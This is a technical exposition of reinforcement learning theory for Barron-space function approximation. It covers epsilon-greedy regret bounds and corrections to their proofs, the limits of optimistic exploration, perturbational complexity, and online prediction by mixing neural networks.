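The constant K comes from *Guarantees for Epsilon-Greedy Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (Dann, Mansour and colleagues, 2022), which defines a myopic exploration gap for each estimated Q-function. The gap is the reward that some other policy would gain over the greedy one, divided by √c, where c is the factor by which the exploring policy underweights the errors that would reveal the difference. The number of episodes the algorithm spends on poor Q-functions scales as the inverse square of the gap, and the paper proves a nearly matching lower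 bound.

In the paper's example, a robot must walk to a goal on a grid in exactly 13 steps. If only the goal gives a reward and the greedy policy always heads the wrong way, the robot must take all 13 correct steps by chance. With four actions and ε = 0.1, the probability of this is 0.025^13, or about 10^(−21). If small rewards mark every second step of the route, the robot needs only two correct steps by chance to find the next reward, which has probability 1/1,600. Small rewards that lead elsewhere are harmful because the robot learns to follow them into a corner and then has to find the goal from there.

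The proof for Barron space uses K only to bound how often the replayed episodes visit certain states, and rewards do not appear in that bound. Helpful rewards could reduce K only indirectly, by leading the earlier policies toward those states. However, Liu and colleagues, following Dann and colleagues, take K to be small when rewards are frequent and helpful, and equal to H when they are sparse. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* repeats this interpretation.

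Dann and colleagues do use the rewards in their argument, but their regret bound contains the Bellman eluder dimension, a measure of how often a learner using a given function class can be surprised. Liu and colleagues note that the related eluder dimension is at least exponential even for two-layer networks.

### Repairing the coverage step

The step that introduces K bounds the largest value of |Γ_h| over all states and actions by its L2 error under μ̄. This requires μ̄ to assign probability at least (ε/|A|)^K to the set where |Γ_h| is near its maximum. To show this, Liu and colleagues bound the probability of the least likely state-action pair, which is usually zero in a continuous state space. Even with finitely many states, the right actions may lead to a given state only rarely, and the proof omits these transition probabilities.

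A smooth error function does not solve the problem. If |Γ_h| has slope at most s and maximum M, it is guaranteed to stay above M/2 only within a distance M/(2s) of its peak, and the share of the cube within that distance shrinks exponentially with d. The step would also give a dimension-free bound on the maximum regression error, which contradicts the lower bound of Long and colleagues. For 100 input variables, that lower bound falls only as n^(−0.015).

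But the regret depends on the average of Γ_h along the paths of two policies, not on the maximum error, so a bound on probability ratios is enough. Any policy takes a given action with probability at most 1, and the ε-greedy policy takes it with probability at least ε/|A|. The transition probabilities are the same for both and cancel in the ratio. So if the starting states come from a fixed distribution, a set of states and actions at step h is at most (|A|/ε)^h times as likely under any policy as under μ̄. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, as in the simulator result, the average error under any policy is at most (|A|/ε)^(h/2) times the L2 error.

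The regret rate stays the same if K is defined as the smallest exponent for which such a bound holds at every step. K is 1 if the actions do not affect the next state, and it never exceeds H. In an intermediate case from Dann and colleagues, switching actions changes the probability of any next state by a factor of at most 1 + 1/H. The ratio is then at most e|A|/ε, so K is again 1, up to a constant factor in the bound.

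Two factors in the published bound also need correcting. The final rate in Barron space is

H^((K+4)/(K+2)) T^((2K+3)/(2K+4)),

without any dependence on the number of actions. But the bound before balancing contains |A|^(K/2), and the best choice of ε turns this into |A|^(K/(K+2)), as in the paper's own Besov theorem. The choice of ε in the Barron theorem omits |A|, which would leave the full factor |A|^(K/2) in the regret. For four actions and K = 10, the two factors are 3.2 and 1,024.

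The bound's term for exploration is also too small. Dann and colleagues derive εHT for episodes whose total reward is at most 1. Liu and colleagues allow a reward of 1 at every step, so one wrong action early in the episode can forfeit a reward of about H, and the regret from exploration can reach about εH²T/2.

With both corrections, the regret is of order

H² |A|^(K/(K+2)) T^((2K+3)/(2K+4)).

With H = 10, four actions and all other constants equal to 1, the published bound falls below HT, the largest possible regret, after 10,000 episodes for any K. The corrected bound falls below HT after 16 million episodes for K = 1 and after about 10^36 for K = 10.

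### Replayed data are not independent

The regression bound assumes that replay produces independent samples, which Liu and colleagues concede is only approximately true. Drawing at random from a large store weakens the dependence between neighboring transitions, but all the stored episodes share a history. Suppose that a warm spell in the first week makes low heating look good, and the controller favors it for the next hundred days. Every later episode then depends on that week, and no method of sampling from the store can remove that dependence.

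Halgryn, Meylahn and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Independence Assumption*, measured the dependence between replayed samples in standard simulated control tasks. They found that the independence assumption failed systematically and that correlations decayed roughly exponentially. For data with such decay, they prove error bounds for deep networks whose rate is worse than for independent data, with an additional penalty that depends on the dimension. They also find DQN's usual sampling with replacement problematic, and propose using either sorted samples without duplicates or contiguous blocks. Their theory covers a replay buffer filled by one fixed policy, but an online learner keeps changing its policy.

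The episodic problem does not need the assumption if the controller updates its policy only after episodes 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and fits each new policy only to the episodes since the last update. Those episodes all use the same policy, so they are independent and identically distributed given the past. At any time, the current policy was fitted to at least about a quarter of the past episodes, so the error t^(−1/4) grows by a factor of at most about √2. A million episodes then require about 20 updates instead of a million.

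Reusing the same episodes at every step h causes a further dependence. The regression bound requires V_(h+1), which appears in the labels at step h, to be a fixed function, but the algorithm fits V_(h+1) to data that include the same next states. Dividing each batch into H parts, one for each step, removes this dependence but multiplies the error by about H^(1/4).

### The remaining assumptions

The condition on the targets is harder to relax. Liu and colleagues require the Bellman operator to map every function with values between 0 and H into one Barron ball of radius R, which restricts the environment in much the same way as the density condition of Long and colleagues.

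To see this, we can apply the operator to a function that equals H on some set of next states and 0 elsewhere, and subtract the result for the zero function. This leaves H times the probability of reaching the set, so this probability is a Barron function of the present state, with norm and therefore slope at most 2R/H. Two states closer together than H/(2R) must therefore have overlapping distributions of next states. In a deterministic system, this is possible only if the next state does not depend on the present one.

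The algorithm must also exactly minimize a non-convex loss at every step. For a training error of H/√t, Liu and colleagues state that the additional regret is of order H² log T, but their inequality gives (|A|/ε)^(K/2) H² √(T log T), which is still smaller than the main term. A training error of order H t^(−1/4) would preserve the rate, but no known algorithm guarantees even this for general Barron targets in polynomial time.

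*On the Convergence and Sample Complexity Analysis of Deep Q-Networks* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) criticizes earlier theory for assuming that the learner finds the global minimum, and analyzes gradient descent with a decreasing ε. It proves that the weights converge geometrically to those of the optimal Q-function, up to an error of order 1/√N for N samples. A larger ε allows a starting point farther from the solution but slows convergence. In place of the global-minimum assumption, the proof assumes that some network of the given size computes the optimal Q-function exactly, that the starting weights are close enough to that network's weights, and that the replayed samples are independent.

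*The Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning* (Muehlebach and He, 2025) bounds regret without using Barron space, for systems whose dynamics belong to a family with p parameters, such as neural networks of a fixed size. Over N time steps, the regret is of order √(d_u N p), where d_u is the number of control inputs. The exponent of N is 1/2, far better than the 5/6 in the Barron bound, but the regret bound falls below N only when N exceeds d_u p. For a two-layer network with 100 inputs, 100 outputs and 1,000 neurons, p is about 200,000. Adding neurons makes this bound worse but does not affect the Barron bound.

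*Finite-Time Convergence and Regret Guarantees for Neural Reinforcement Learning in POMDPs* (2026) obtains a regret of order N^(5/6), up to logarithmic factors, when the learner sees only part of the state. The exponent is the same as for K = 1 in Barron space, but the analysis is in the NTK regime.

### Why random exploration often works

With K = H, the bound is useless for long episodes, yet DQN learns many games with thousands of steps. Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments*, offer an explanation. Let Q^1 be the Q-function of the policy that acts uniformly at random, and obtain Q^2, Q^3 and so on by applying the Bellman operator repeatedly. In many environments, acting greedily on Q^k is already optimal for a small k. If the total reward is at most 1 and the best action's Q^k value exceeds the next best by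 at least Δ everywhere, the effective horizon is

k + log_|A|(1/Δ²),

or the smallest such value over all k. The number of samples is exponential only in this quantity. For four actions, k = 2 and Δ = 0.1, the exponential factor is 4² · 100 = 1,600, however long the episode. An episode of 100 steps has 4^100, or about 10^60, action sequences.

*Bridging RL Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (2023) introduced the effective horizon for deterministic environments. Laidlaw and colleagues later made 155 of these environments random by repeating the previous action with probability 25% at each step. In more than half of them, acting greedily on Q^1 reached at least 95% of the best return.

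They also designed an algorithm, SQIRL, that explores at random and then fits Q^1, …, Q^k by regression. It needs only a regression method that generalizes to new samples from the same distribution. The a priori estimate gives this kind of guarantee for Barron functions. SQIRL finds a good policy but is not designed to limit regret during learning.

Learning several tasks together can also make ε-greedy exploration efficient. *Sample Efficient Myopic Exploration Through Multitask Reinforcement Learning with Diverse Tasks* (2024) proves a polynomial sample bound for an algorithm that explores each task with the ε-greedy policies of the others. If the tasks are diverse enough, an optimal policy for one task reaches the states that another requires, and a few random actions are enough to complete the exploration.

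Laidlaw and colleagues compared SQIRL with DQN and with PPO (proximal policy optimization), another widely used algorithm. SQIRL found an optimal policy in 85% of the environments where both DQN and PPO did, and in none of the environments where both failed.

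## When reinforcement learning in Barron space still needs exponentially many samples

The usual alternative to ε-greedy exploration is optimism, in which the learner adds an uncertainty bonus to each action's estimated value and takes the action with the highest total. Optimism works well for linear models, but it can fail for Barron functions of many variables because the uncertainty about any single action shrinks far more slowly than the average error. In some problems, no other algorithm can do better.

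### Acting on an upper bound

The simplest case is a bandit, in which the learner repeatedly chooses an action a and receives a reward with mean f(a). An upper confidence bound is a function U that, with high probability, satisfies U(a) ≥ f(a) at every action. The optimistic learner takes the action a with the largest U(a). If a* is the best action, then

f(a*) − f(a) ≤ U(a*) − f(a) ≤ U(a) − f(a).

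The lost reward is at most the gap between the upper bound and the true reward at the chosen action. If the gap is small, the action is nearly optimal. If it is large, trying the action gives information that lowers the bound.

Long and Han's 2023 review describes the version for episodes of H steps, a form of fitted Q-iteration that adds the bonus to each Q_h before computing the labels for step h−1. If the rewards and transition probabilities are linear in p known features, the bonus is proportional to the standard deviation of the regression estimate, and the regret over T episodes is of order √(p³H⁴T), up to logarithmic factors, for any number of states and actions. With p = 100, H = 10 and other constants equal to 1, this bound falls below the largest possible regret after 100 million episodes.

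The first inequality requires U to be valid at a*. The learner does not know which action is a*, so U must be valid everywhere. A bound on the L2 error does not provide such a U, because the estimate may still be much too low at a*.

### What n function values leave undetermined

Long and Han prove a lower bound on how fast any such U can approach the truth. Let f belong to an RKHS with norm at most 1, and let the kernel satisfy k(x, x) ≤ 1. The learner sees the exact values of f at n points. Let λ_1 ≥ λ_2 ≥ … be the eigenvalues of the kernel for some distribution ρ of inputs, and let

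R_n = λ_(n+1) + λ_(n+2) + …

be the sum of those left over after the first n. Then:

- For any estimate, the largest error at a single point is at least √R_n for some f.
- For any estimate that is an upper bound for every f in the class, the average gap between the estimate and the truth under ρ is at least R_n for some f.

To prove both, suppose that all n values are zero. Let P(x) be the largest value at x of any function that has norm at most 1 and vanishes at the n points. The function that attains this value and its negative produce the same data, so every estimate has an error of at least P(x) at x for one of them. An upper bound must be at least P(x) at every x, and the true function may be zero everywhere, so the average gap between them can be as large as the average of P.

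It remains to show that P is large. Each observed value fixes one direction in the RKHS, and P(x)² is the part of k(x, x) that these n directions do not account for. The average of k(x, x) under ρ is the sum of all the eigenvalues, and n directions account for at most λ_1 + … + λ_n of it. The average of P² is therefore at least the sum of the remaining eigenvalues, R_n, so P is at least √R_n at some point. Since P never exceeds 1, P is at least P² everywhere, so the average of P is also at least R_n.

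A linear model with p features has only p nonzero eigenvalues, so R_n is zero once n reaches p, which is why optimism works for such models. For ReLU neurons with directions distributed uniformly on the sphere, R_n is of order n^(−3/(d−1)), so √R_n is the limit on the maximum error from the 2021 analysis of fitted Q-iteration. Functions with norm at most 1 in this RKHS also have Barron norm at most 1, so both lower bounds hold for Barron functions too. Long and Han note that the Laplace kernel exp(−|x − x′|) and the NTK have similarly slow decay.

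For this ReLU kernel, R_n equals the mean squared error of the best n fixed features in approximating a neuron with a random direction. The earlier table of errors for a single neuron with 100 inputs therefore also bounds the error at the worst point, as a fraction of the largest value any function in the class takes. Halving the lower bound on the average gap takes 2^33 (8.6 billion) times as many samples.

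Barron's original Fourier class has the same problem. Any n points in the cube leave a gap of width about n^(−1/d), which has room for a small smooth bump. The bump is zero at all n points, so no method can detect it from the values there. If its Fourier transform is nonnegative, apart from the phases that shift it into place, the integral of the transform's absolute value equals the bump's height. Its frequencies are of order n^(1/d), so a bump with norm 1 in the spectral Barron space of order s can have a height of order n^(−s/d). For s = 1 and d = 100, halving this height takes 2^100, or about 10^30, times as many samples. The bump's L2 norm is much smaller, of order n^(−1/2−s/d). *L^p sampling numbers for the Fourier-analytic Barron space* (2022) derives almost optimal upper bounds for both the uniform and L2 errors.

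### A bandit whose reward is one neuron

Consider an environment with one state, one step per episode and the unit sphere in d dimensions as the set of actions. The learner has to find the maximum of a Barron function from n of its values. Dong, Yang and Ma (2022), in *Provable Model-based Nonlinear Bandit and Reinforcement Learning*, show that this can take exponentially many samples even if the reward is a single ReLU neuron,

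f(a) = σ(θ·a − t),

with an unknown unit vector θ. The reward is zero except on a cap of the sphere around θ, and it reaches its maximum of 1 − t at a = θ. Until the learner finds the cap, every reward is zero. If θ is uniformly random, each action lands in the cap with a probability equal to the cap's share of the sphere. The table shows what follows for d = 100.

| Threshold t | Largest reward | Share of actions with any reward | Actions needed for an even chance of finding one |
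|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.02 | at least 22 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 5 × 10^(−8) | at least 10 million |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 9 × 10^(−38) | at least 5 × 10^36 |

All these functions have Barron norm below 2. The last one is trivial to learn by ordinary regression with uniformly distributed inputs, since the zero function already has an L2 error below 10^(−19). In a bandit, however, the tiny region where the function is nonzero is the only place with any reward.

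Dong and colleagues state that finding an action within ε of the best takes at least on the order of ε^(−(d−2)) samples. Their proof uses caps with a largest reward of ε whose centers are a distance ε apart, and assumes that these caps do not overlap. But such a cap has a radius of √(2ε), which is 0.45 for ε = 0.1. With enough distance between the centers, the argument gives

ε^(−(d−1)/2).

Without noise, this exponent is the best possible. About ε^(−(d−1)/2) evenly spread actions are enough to hit every cap of this size, and about d more actions inside the cap determine θ exactly, for a total that is still exponential in d.

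The same argument works for the smoother neuron σ(θ·a − t)², so it also needs exponentially many samples. Some optimistic algorithms for neural networks use the neural tangent kernel (NTK) and have regret bounds that depend on the effective dimension of a kernel matrix. Dong and colleagues point out that this effective dimension should be exponential in d for their hard rewards, because no algorithm can find the maximum with polynomially many samples.

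### The eluder dimension

Analyses of optimistic algorithms often bound the regret in terms of the eluder dimension of the function class. An action is independent of earlier actions at accuracy ε if two functions in the class can differ by more than ε at that action even though their squared differences at the earlier actions sum to at most ε². The eluder dimension at accuracy ε is the length of the longest sequence in which, for some fixed ε′ ≥ ε, each action is independent of those before it at accuracy ε′. For linear functions of p features, it is p up to a logarithmic factor.

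For single ReLU neurons, the eluder dimension is exponential in d. If the caps centered at θ_1, θ_2, …, θ_N do not overlap, the neurons with centers θ_i and θ_(i+1) are both zero at θ_1, …, θ_(i−1), but at θ_i the first equals 1 − t and the second is zero. Each center is therefore independent of the earlier ones. For t = 0.9 and d = 100, there is room for at least 400 billion such caps. The published lower bound, of order ε^(−(d−1)), uses the same incorrect spacing as the bandit proof, and correcting it halves the exponent here too.

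A large eluder dimension makes the regret bound useless, but optimism might still work in practice. Dong and colleagues show that it can fail even when the true reward is linear. Their class contains the rewards

f(a) = (θ_1·a)/64 + α σ(θ_2·a − 31/32),

where θ_1 and θ_2 are unit vectors and α lies between 0 and 1. Three ReLU neurons are enough for such a function, and its Barron norm is at most 2. Suppose that α is actually 0, so the largest reward is 1/64. If no past action lies within a distance of 1/4 of some direction θ_2, the data are also consistent with α = 1 for that θ_2. If θ_2 also makes an angle of at most 90 degrees with θ_1, the upper confidence bound there is at least 1/32, twice the best true reward.

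An optimistic learner therefore keeps exploring until it has taken an action within 1/4 of every such direction. With d = 100, this takes more than 10^60 actions. If the rewards contain no noise, a learner that assumed a linear reward would need only 100 actions to determine the reward function exactly.

### Settling for a local maximum

Since finding the global maximum can take exponentially many samples, Dong and colleagues aim for an approximate local maximum, an action where the slope of the reward is small and the reward doesn't curve upward much in any direction. Their algorithm, ViOlin, maintains a distribution over models of the reward and takes the action with the highest average predicted reward. It also tries actions very close to the previous one and uses the differences in reward to train the models to predict slope and curvature as well as reward. If the previous action was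 not near a local maximum, accurate models predict which direction improves the reward, and the next action earns more.

One of their examples is a two-layer network with smooth neurons. The absolute values of each neuron's inner weights sum to at most 1, and so do those of the output weights. This limits the path norm, as in Barron space. The reward for action a is the network's output minus |a|²/2. Regret over T rounds, measured against the worst approximate local maximum, is of order T^(3/4)/ε², where ε is the largest slope allowed at such a maximum. This bound depends on the number of action variables only through logarithms. If all output weights are negative and the neuron function is convex and increasing, the reward is concave, so every local maximum is global. The ordinary regret is then of order T^(7/8), so halving the average regret takes 256 times as many rounds.

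A local maximum may have a very low reward. In the cap example, every action outside the cap has zero slope and curvature, so it counts as a local maximum with reward 0. The method also needs noiseless rewards, because it compares rewards at nearly identical actions. With Gaussian noise of variance 1, even a linear reward θ·a, where θ is known to be one of the d coordinate directions, requires on the order of d samples.

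Dong and colleagues extend the T^(3/4) bound to reinforcement learning with deterministic transitions, which the density condition for fitted Q-iteration mostly excludes. The bound holds only if the policies are random and their value functions vary smoothly with the state and the policy parameters.

### Perturbational complexity

A bandit learner can choose any action directly. In longer problems, the transitions limit which states a policy can reach, so an error in the estimated reward matters only where some policy can reach it. Long and Han (2022) use this idea in *Perturbational Complexity by Distribution Mismatch* to measure how difficult a reinforcement learning problem is. Suppose first that the learner knows the transition probabilities but not the rewards, which have norm at most 1 in a given function space, and that it has a simulator that returns noisy rewards for any state and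 action.

Let Π be the set of all state-action distributions that some policy produces at some step. For a sampling distribution ν, consider every function g that has norm at most 1 and L2 error at most ε under ν. Regression on samples from ν cannot rule out such a g as its error. The perturbation response of ν is the largest absolute value of the mean of g, over all such g and all distributions in Π. The perturbational complexity Δ(ε) is the smallest response over all choices of ν. If there is only one policy and one step, the learner can sample from that policy's own distribution, and Δ(ε) is at most ε. If Π contains every distribution, Δ(ε) bounds the error at the worst single point.

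Long and Han prove that every algorithm with n samples has an expected error of at least

Δ(n^(−1/2))/12

in estimating the best total reward, for some reward function in the class. To see why, compare an environment in which all rewards are zero with one in which the reward at a single step is g. Let ν be the average distribution of the algorithm's own queries when all rewards are zero. By the definition of Δ, there is a g with L2 size at most n^(−1/2) under ν whose average under some policy is at least (2/3)Δ(n^(−1/2)). The noise has variance 1, so n samples of so small a signal barely change the distribution of the data: the probability of any outcome differs by at most 1/2 between the two environments. But the best total rewards differ by at least (2/3)Δ(n^(−1/2)), so on one of them the algorithm is wrong by at least half of that with a probability of at least 1/4.

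For the upper bound, the learner draws n samples per step from the best ν, fits the rewards by least squares among functions of norm at most 1, and computes the optimal policy for the fitted rewards. The regression error is of order n^(−1/4) in L2. By the definition of Δ, it changes the expected reward of any policy by at most of order Δ(n^(−1/4)) per step. The final policy therefore loses at most of order

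H · Δ(n^(−1/4)),

up to logarithmic factors. The lower bound holds for any function space whose norm limits the largest value, including Barron space. The upper bounds depend more on the space:

| Bound | Transitions | In an RKHS | In Barron space |
|---|---|---|---|
| Δ(n^(−1/2))/12, lower | known or unknown | proved | proved |
| H · Δ(n^(−1/4)), upper | known | proved, with a convex fitting problem | holds, but no efficient fitting method is known |
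| H³ · Δ(n^(−1/4)), upper | unknown | proved if the Bellman operator raises the norm by at most 1 | not proved |

When the transitions are unknown, the definition of Δ changes because the learner must find a good ν by sampling. The upper bound then uses fitted Q-iteration.

The lower bound evaluates Δ at n^(−1/2) and the upper bound at n^(−1/4), which leaves a gap. If Δ(ε) is proportional to ε, the number of samples needed for an error of 0.01 is between the order of 10^4 and 10^8. Despite the gap, both bounds give a sample count exponential in d if Δ(ε) falls only like ε^(c/d) for a fixed c, and neither does if the exponent is independent of d. The lower bound relies on noisy, unknown rewards. Long and Han leave open what happens when the rewards are known or contain no noise, as well as a matching theory for learners that have to run whole episodes.

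### Two actions on a sphere

The difficulty can arise even with only two actions. In Long and Han's second example, the state is a point on the unit sphere in d dimensions. At each step, the controller turns one of the angles that describe the point by +δ or −δ, cycling through the angles in order. The starting state is uniformly random, the transitions are deterministic, and the learner knows them exactly. It only has to learn the reward, and it can query a simulator for the reward at any point.

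If δ is small and the episode is long, the controller can steer from any starting state to within about δ of any target. This takes on the order of 1/δ steps. The set Π then contains distributions that are almost entirely concentrated near a single point, so the learner needs an estimate of the reward that is accurate at almost every point. For rewards in the RKHS of the Laplace kernel, Long and Han prove that no bound of the form

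Δ(n^(−1/2)) ≤ C_d H^q n^(−β)

can hold for all d, H, n and δ if q and β are positive and the same in every dimension. Only the constant C_d may depend on d.

The argument carries over to Barron rewards. For every sampling distribution ν, some function in the Barron unit ball has L2 size at most n^(−1/2) under ν and still reaches a height of order n^(−3/(2(d−1))) at some point. A Barron function of norm 1 has slope at most 1, so a controller that comes within a small fraction of that height of the point collects almost the full reward. This requires a δ of order n^(−3/(2(d−1))) and an episode length of order 1/δ. Substituting both into the proposed bound gives

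β ≤ 3(q + 1)/(2(d − 1)).

If the bound is allowed to grow like H³, then β is at most 0.06 for d = 100, and halving the bound at a fixed episode length takes at least 90,000 times as many samples. For d = 1,000, it takes about 10^50 times as many.

### What restores feasibility

The problem disappears if policies cannot concentrate too much probability in any region relative to a fixed distribution ν. If the concentration coefficients are at most κ for some ν, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives Δ(ε) ≤ κε, which depends on d only through κ. Long and Han also prove a weaker version. If the L^p(ν) norms of the probability ratios are at most M for some p between 1 and 2, then Δ(n^(−1/2)) ≤ 2M n^(1/p−1), which is 2M n^(−1/3) for p = 1.5. They state this result for an RKHS, but the proof only needs functions with values between −1 and 1, so it also covers the Barron unit ball. On the sphere, no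 such limit is available because the controller can concentrate almost all the probability anywhere. Randomness in the transitions would spread the probability out.

Another way is to assume a kernel whose eigenvalues fall quickly. If the i-th eigenvalue is of order i^(−α) with α > 1 and all the eigenfunctions share a common bound, then Δ(n^(−1/2)) is at most of order

n^(−(α−1)/(2α)),

even if policies can produce every distribution. For α = 3 this is n^(−1/3). For the ReLU kernel with 100 inputs, α is only 1.03 and the exponent is about 0.015. Optimism also works for kernels with fast decay, because the leftover sum R_n is then small. But this assumption gives up most of Barron space, whose unit ball contains the unit ball of the slowly decaying ReLU kernel. The common bound on the eigenfunctions is a further restriction, since it can fail even for infinitely smooth kernels.

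Structure in the reward can help even if policies can reach any state and action and the eigenvalues fall slowly. In regression, a target that depends on a single direction is easy to learn, but the cap reward also has this structure and is still almost impossible to find. In a bandit, it matters whether an arbitrary action gives any information about the direction. If the reward is φ(θ·a) for a known, strictly increasing φ with bounded derivatives, every action does, and Dong and colleagues cite algorithms whose regret is polynomial in d. For example, replacing the ReLU with a logistic function makes every local maximum on the sphere a global one. A ReLU neuron with threshold 0 is also easy to learn without noise, since half of all actions earn a reward and about d rewards from that side of the sphere determine θ.

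## Online prediction and systems with memory

A weather service that forecasts tomorrow's temperature finds out a day later how wrong it was, whatever it predicted. Its problem is easier than a bandit, where the learner sees only the reward of the action it takes. In round t, an online predictor receives an input x_t, predicts a number p_t and then sees the outcome y_t. After n rounds, its average regret against a function h is

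(1/n) Σ [(y_t − p_t)²/2 − (y_t − h(x_t))²/2].

The bounds below hold for every sequence of bounded inputs and outcomes, even one that an opponent picks. They are possible because h is evaluated on the same inputs as the learner. This is not true in reinforcement learning, where a different policy would have visited different states.

### Mixing candidates by past success

Suppose first that the learner has a finite list of S candidate functions f_1, …, f_S. It predicts with a weighted average of them, giving candidate k a weight proportional to e^(−βL_k), where L_k is half the sum of the candidate's squared errors so far and β is the learning rate. With β = 1/4, a candidate with L_k = 10 gets e ≈ 2.7 times the weight of one with L_k = 14.

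Let W_t be the plain average of e^(−βL_k) over the list after t rounds, so that W_0 = 1. The ratio W_t/W_(t−1) is the weighted average of exp(−β(y_t − f_k(x_t))²/2), with the weights the learner used in round t. If no candidate is ever off by more than C and β = 1/C², then exp(−β(y_t − p)²/2) is a concave function of the prediction p over the relevant range. Its value at the average prediction is therefore at least the average of its values:

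exp(−β(y_t − p_t)²/2) ≥ W_t/W_(t−1).

Multiplying these inequalities over all rounds leaves W_n on the right. Since W_n contains the term e^(−βL_k)/S for every k, taking logarithms gives

learner's total loss ≤ L_k + (ln S)/β for every candidate k.

A million candidates cost at most 13.8/β in total, however long the sequence. Per round, the cost is (ln S)/(βn).

### A finite list that covers infinitely wide networks

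The comparison function h should be allowed to be any two-layer network with total weight at most V, including infinitely wide ones. McDonald's doctoral thesis under Andrew Barron, *Computation and Estimation for Neural Networks via Log-Concave Coupling* (2025), reduces this class to a finite list by sampling twice. The inputs lie in [−1, 1]^d, and each neuron ψ(w·x) has ‖w‖_1 ≤ 1. The activation ψ must have two bounded derivatives, so the theory covers tanh and the squared ReLU but not the ReLU itself. For simplicity, we take ψ to be tanh, whose value and second derivative are both below 1 in absolute value.

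Maurey's argument replaces h with m randomly drawn neurons, each with output weight V/m. (A negative output weight is unnecessary, because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z).) There are still infinitely many possible weight vectors w. To round one of them, draw q coordinates at random, choosing coordinate j with probability |w_j| and drawing nothing with the remaining probability. The rounded vector w′ is the average of the q draws, each with the sign of its w_j. Then w′·x is an average of q independent numbers between −1 and 1, so its mean is w·x and its variance is at most 1/q. Each draw has at most 2d + 1 outcomes, so the list contains at most (2d + 1)^(qm) networks, and

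ln S ≤ qm ln(2d + 1).

Let F be the output of the random network at x_t. The average of (y_t − F)² is (y_t − E[F])² plus the variance of F, which is at most V²/m. The mean E[F] differs from h(x_t) by at most V/(2q), since the first-order effect of rounding averages to zero and only the curvature of ψ contributes. Half the squared error of the random network therefore exceeds that of h by at most V²/(2m) + CV/(2q) on average. This holds in every round, so at least one network on the list does this well over the whole sequence. Which one depends on the data, but the learner mixes all of them and does not need to know. Its average regret against h is at most

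qm ln(2d + 1)/(βn) + V²/(2m) + CV/(2q).

The dimension appears only inside the logarithm. If m and q are both of order (n/ln d)^(1/3), the bound is of order (ln d/n)^(1/3).

For example, suppose the outcomes lie between −1 and 1 and V = 1, so that C = 2 and β = 1/4. With d = 1,000 inputs and a million rounds, the best choice is about m = 20 and q = 40, and the regret bound is 0.074 per round. Always predicting 0 loses at most 0.5 per round. The list of up to 10^2641 networks adds only 0.024 to the bound. Rounding each of the 20,000 inner weights separately to one of ten values would add 0.18, and this term would grow in proportion to d.

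Because the ReLU has a kink, rounding can shift the mean by order 1/√q, and the same calculation then gives (ln d/n)^(1/4).

McDonald describes the same mixture in Bayesian terms. The prior is uniform over the list, and the weights are the posterior probabilities that would follow if the outcomes had Gaussian noise of variance 1/β. His regret bound for the mixture is of order (ln d/n)^(1/4), because his proof has an additional term proportional to β, so β must shrink as n grows. The concavity step above avoids that term when the learner knows a bound on the outcomes in advance. So that m and q need not be fixed in advance, McDonald suggests mixing over many settings of them, which adds only the logarithm of the number of settings to ln S.

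McDonald also reaches the exponent 1/3 with a greedy version, which adds one neuron at a time, as Jones's procedure does. Instead of searching for the best neuron, he takes a weighted average over all rounded neurons, with weights that depend on how well each fits the remaining errors. He adds each new average to the network with a small weight α of about (ln m)/m. A single neuron then changes the prediction so little that β can stay at 1. Each step averages over about (2d + 1)^q neurons, or 10^132 in the example.

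### From regret to error on new inputs

The regret bound also covers the ordinary setting with independent samples. The learner runs through the n samples once and averages the n + 1 predictors it produces. Each predictor is computed before the next sample arrives, so its expected loss on that sample equals its expected loss on new data. The squared loss is convex, so the loss of the averaged predictor is at most the average loss of the individual predictors.

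McDonald's risk bounds require independent samples, inputs in [−1, 1]^d, a bounded target, and noise (not necessarily Gaussian) with mean zero and bounded variance. If the target lies outside the class of total weight V, the bounds also include its squared distance from the class. The table gives the order of the remaining squared error. For comparison, the last row gives a 2019 result of Barron and Jason Klusowski for the network that minimizes the training loss exactly. No known algorithm finds this network in polynomial time.

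| Method | Squared error | Samples to halve the bound |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture of whole networks | (ln d/n)^(1/4) | 16 times |
| The same, if the target lies in the class | (ln d/n)^(2/7) | 11 times |
| Greedy mixture | (ln d/n)^(1/3) | 8 times |
| Exact minimizer of the training loss | (ln d/n)^(1/2) | 4 times |

### Sampling instead of searching

No computer can add up 10^2641 networks. The usual substitute is Markov chain Monte Carlo, which approximates the mixture by averaging the networks visited on a random walk through the weights. The walk visits each network roughly in proportion to its posterior probability. It is provably fast when the posterior density is log-concave, meaning that its logarithm curves downward in every direction, as a Gaussian's does. But the posterior of a neural network has many separate peaks, and a walk can stay near one of them for a very long time.

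*Rapid Bayesian Computation and Estimation for Neural Networks via Log-Concave Coupling* (McDonald and Barron, 2024) replaces the finite list with a uniform prior over all weight vectors with ‖w‖_1 ≤ 1 and splits the posterior into two log-concave pieces. The logarithm of the posterior can curve upward only because ψ is nonlinear. For neuron k and sample i, this upward curvature is at most βCV/m times the squared change in w_k·x_i.

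To cancel it, they introduce an auxiliary variable for each pair of a neuron and a sample,

ξ_ik = w_k·x_i + Gaussian noise of variance 1/ρ.

Conditioning on ξ adds the term −(ρ/2)(ξ_ik − w_k·x_i)² to the log density of the weights for each i and k. This term is concave, with second derivative −ρ in w_k·x_i. If ρ is at least βCV/m, the density of the weights given ξ is log-concave. (McDonald and Barron use twice this value because they also exclude extreme values of ξ.) An algorithm can therefore draw ξ and then the weights given ξ.

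This helps only if the density of ξ is itself log-concave. That requires the weights to be nearly determined by ξ, in the sense that, given ξ, no combination of the numbers w_k·x_i with unit-length coefficients has a variance above 1/ρ. High dimension helps here, because a typical w from the uniform prior spreads its total weight over all d coordinates, and w·x is then only of order 1/√d. McDonald and Barron prove that the density of ξ is log-concave if

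md ≥ A(βn)² and m ln(2md/δ) ≤ βn,

where δ is a small constant, at most 0.05, and A depends on V, ψ and the largest outcome.

In the example with V = 1 and outcomes between −1 and 1, A is about 800. With 10,000 samples and β = 1/4, the second condition limits the network to about 96 neurons, and the first condition then requires about 50 million inputs. McDonald and Barron conjecture that conditioning on ξ never makes the weights vary more than they do under the prior. If so, about 200 inputs would be enough.

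They point out that one can always satisfy the condition by repeating the inputs. Listing each of 1,000 inputs 50,000 times gives d = 50 million without changing which functions the network can compute. But it does change the prior, and with the changed prior the method loses its accuracy guarantee.

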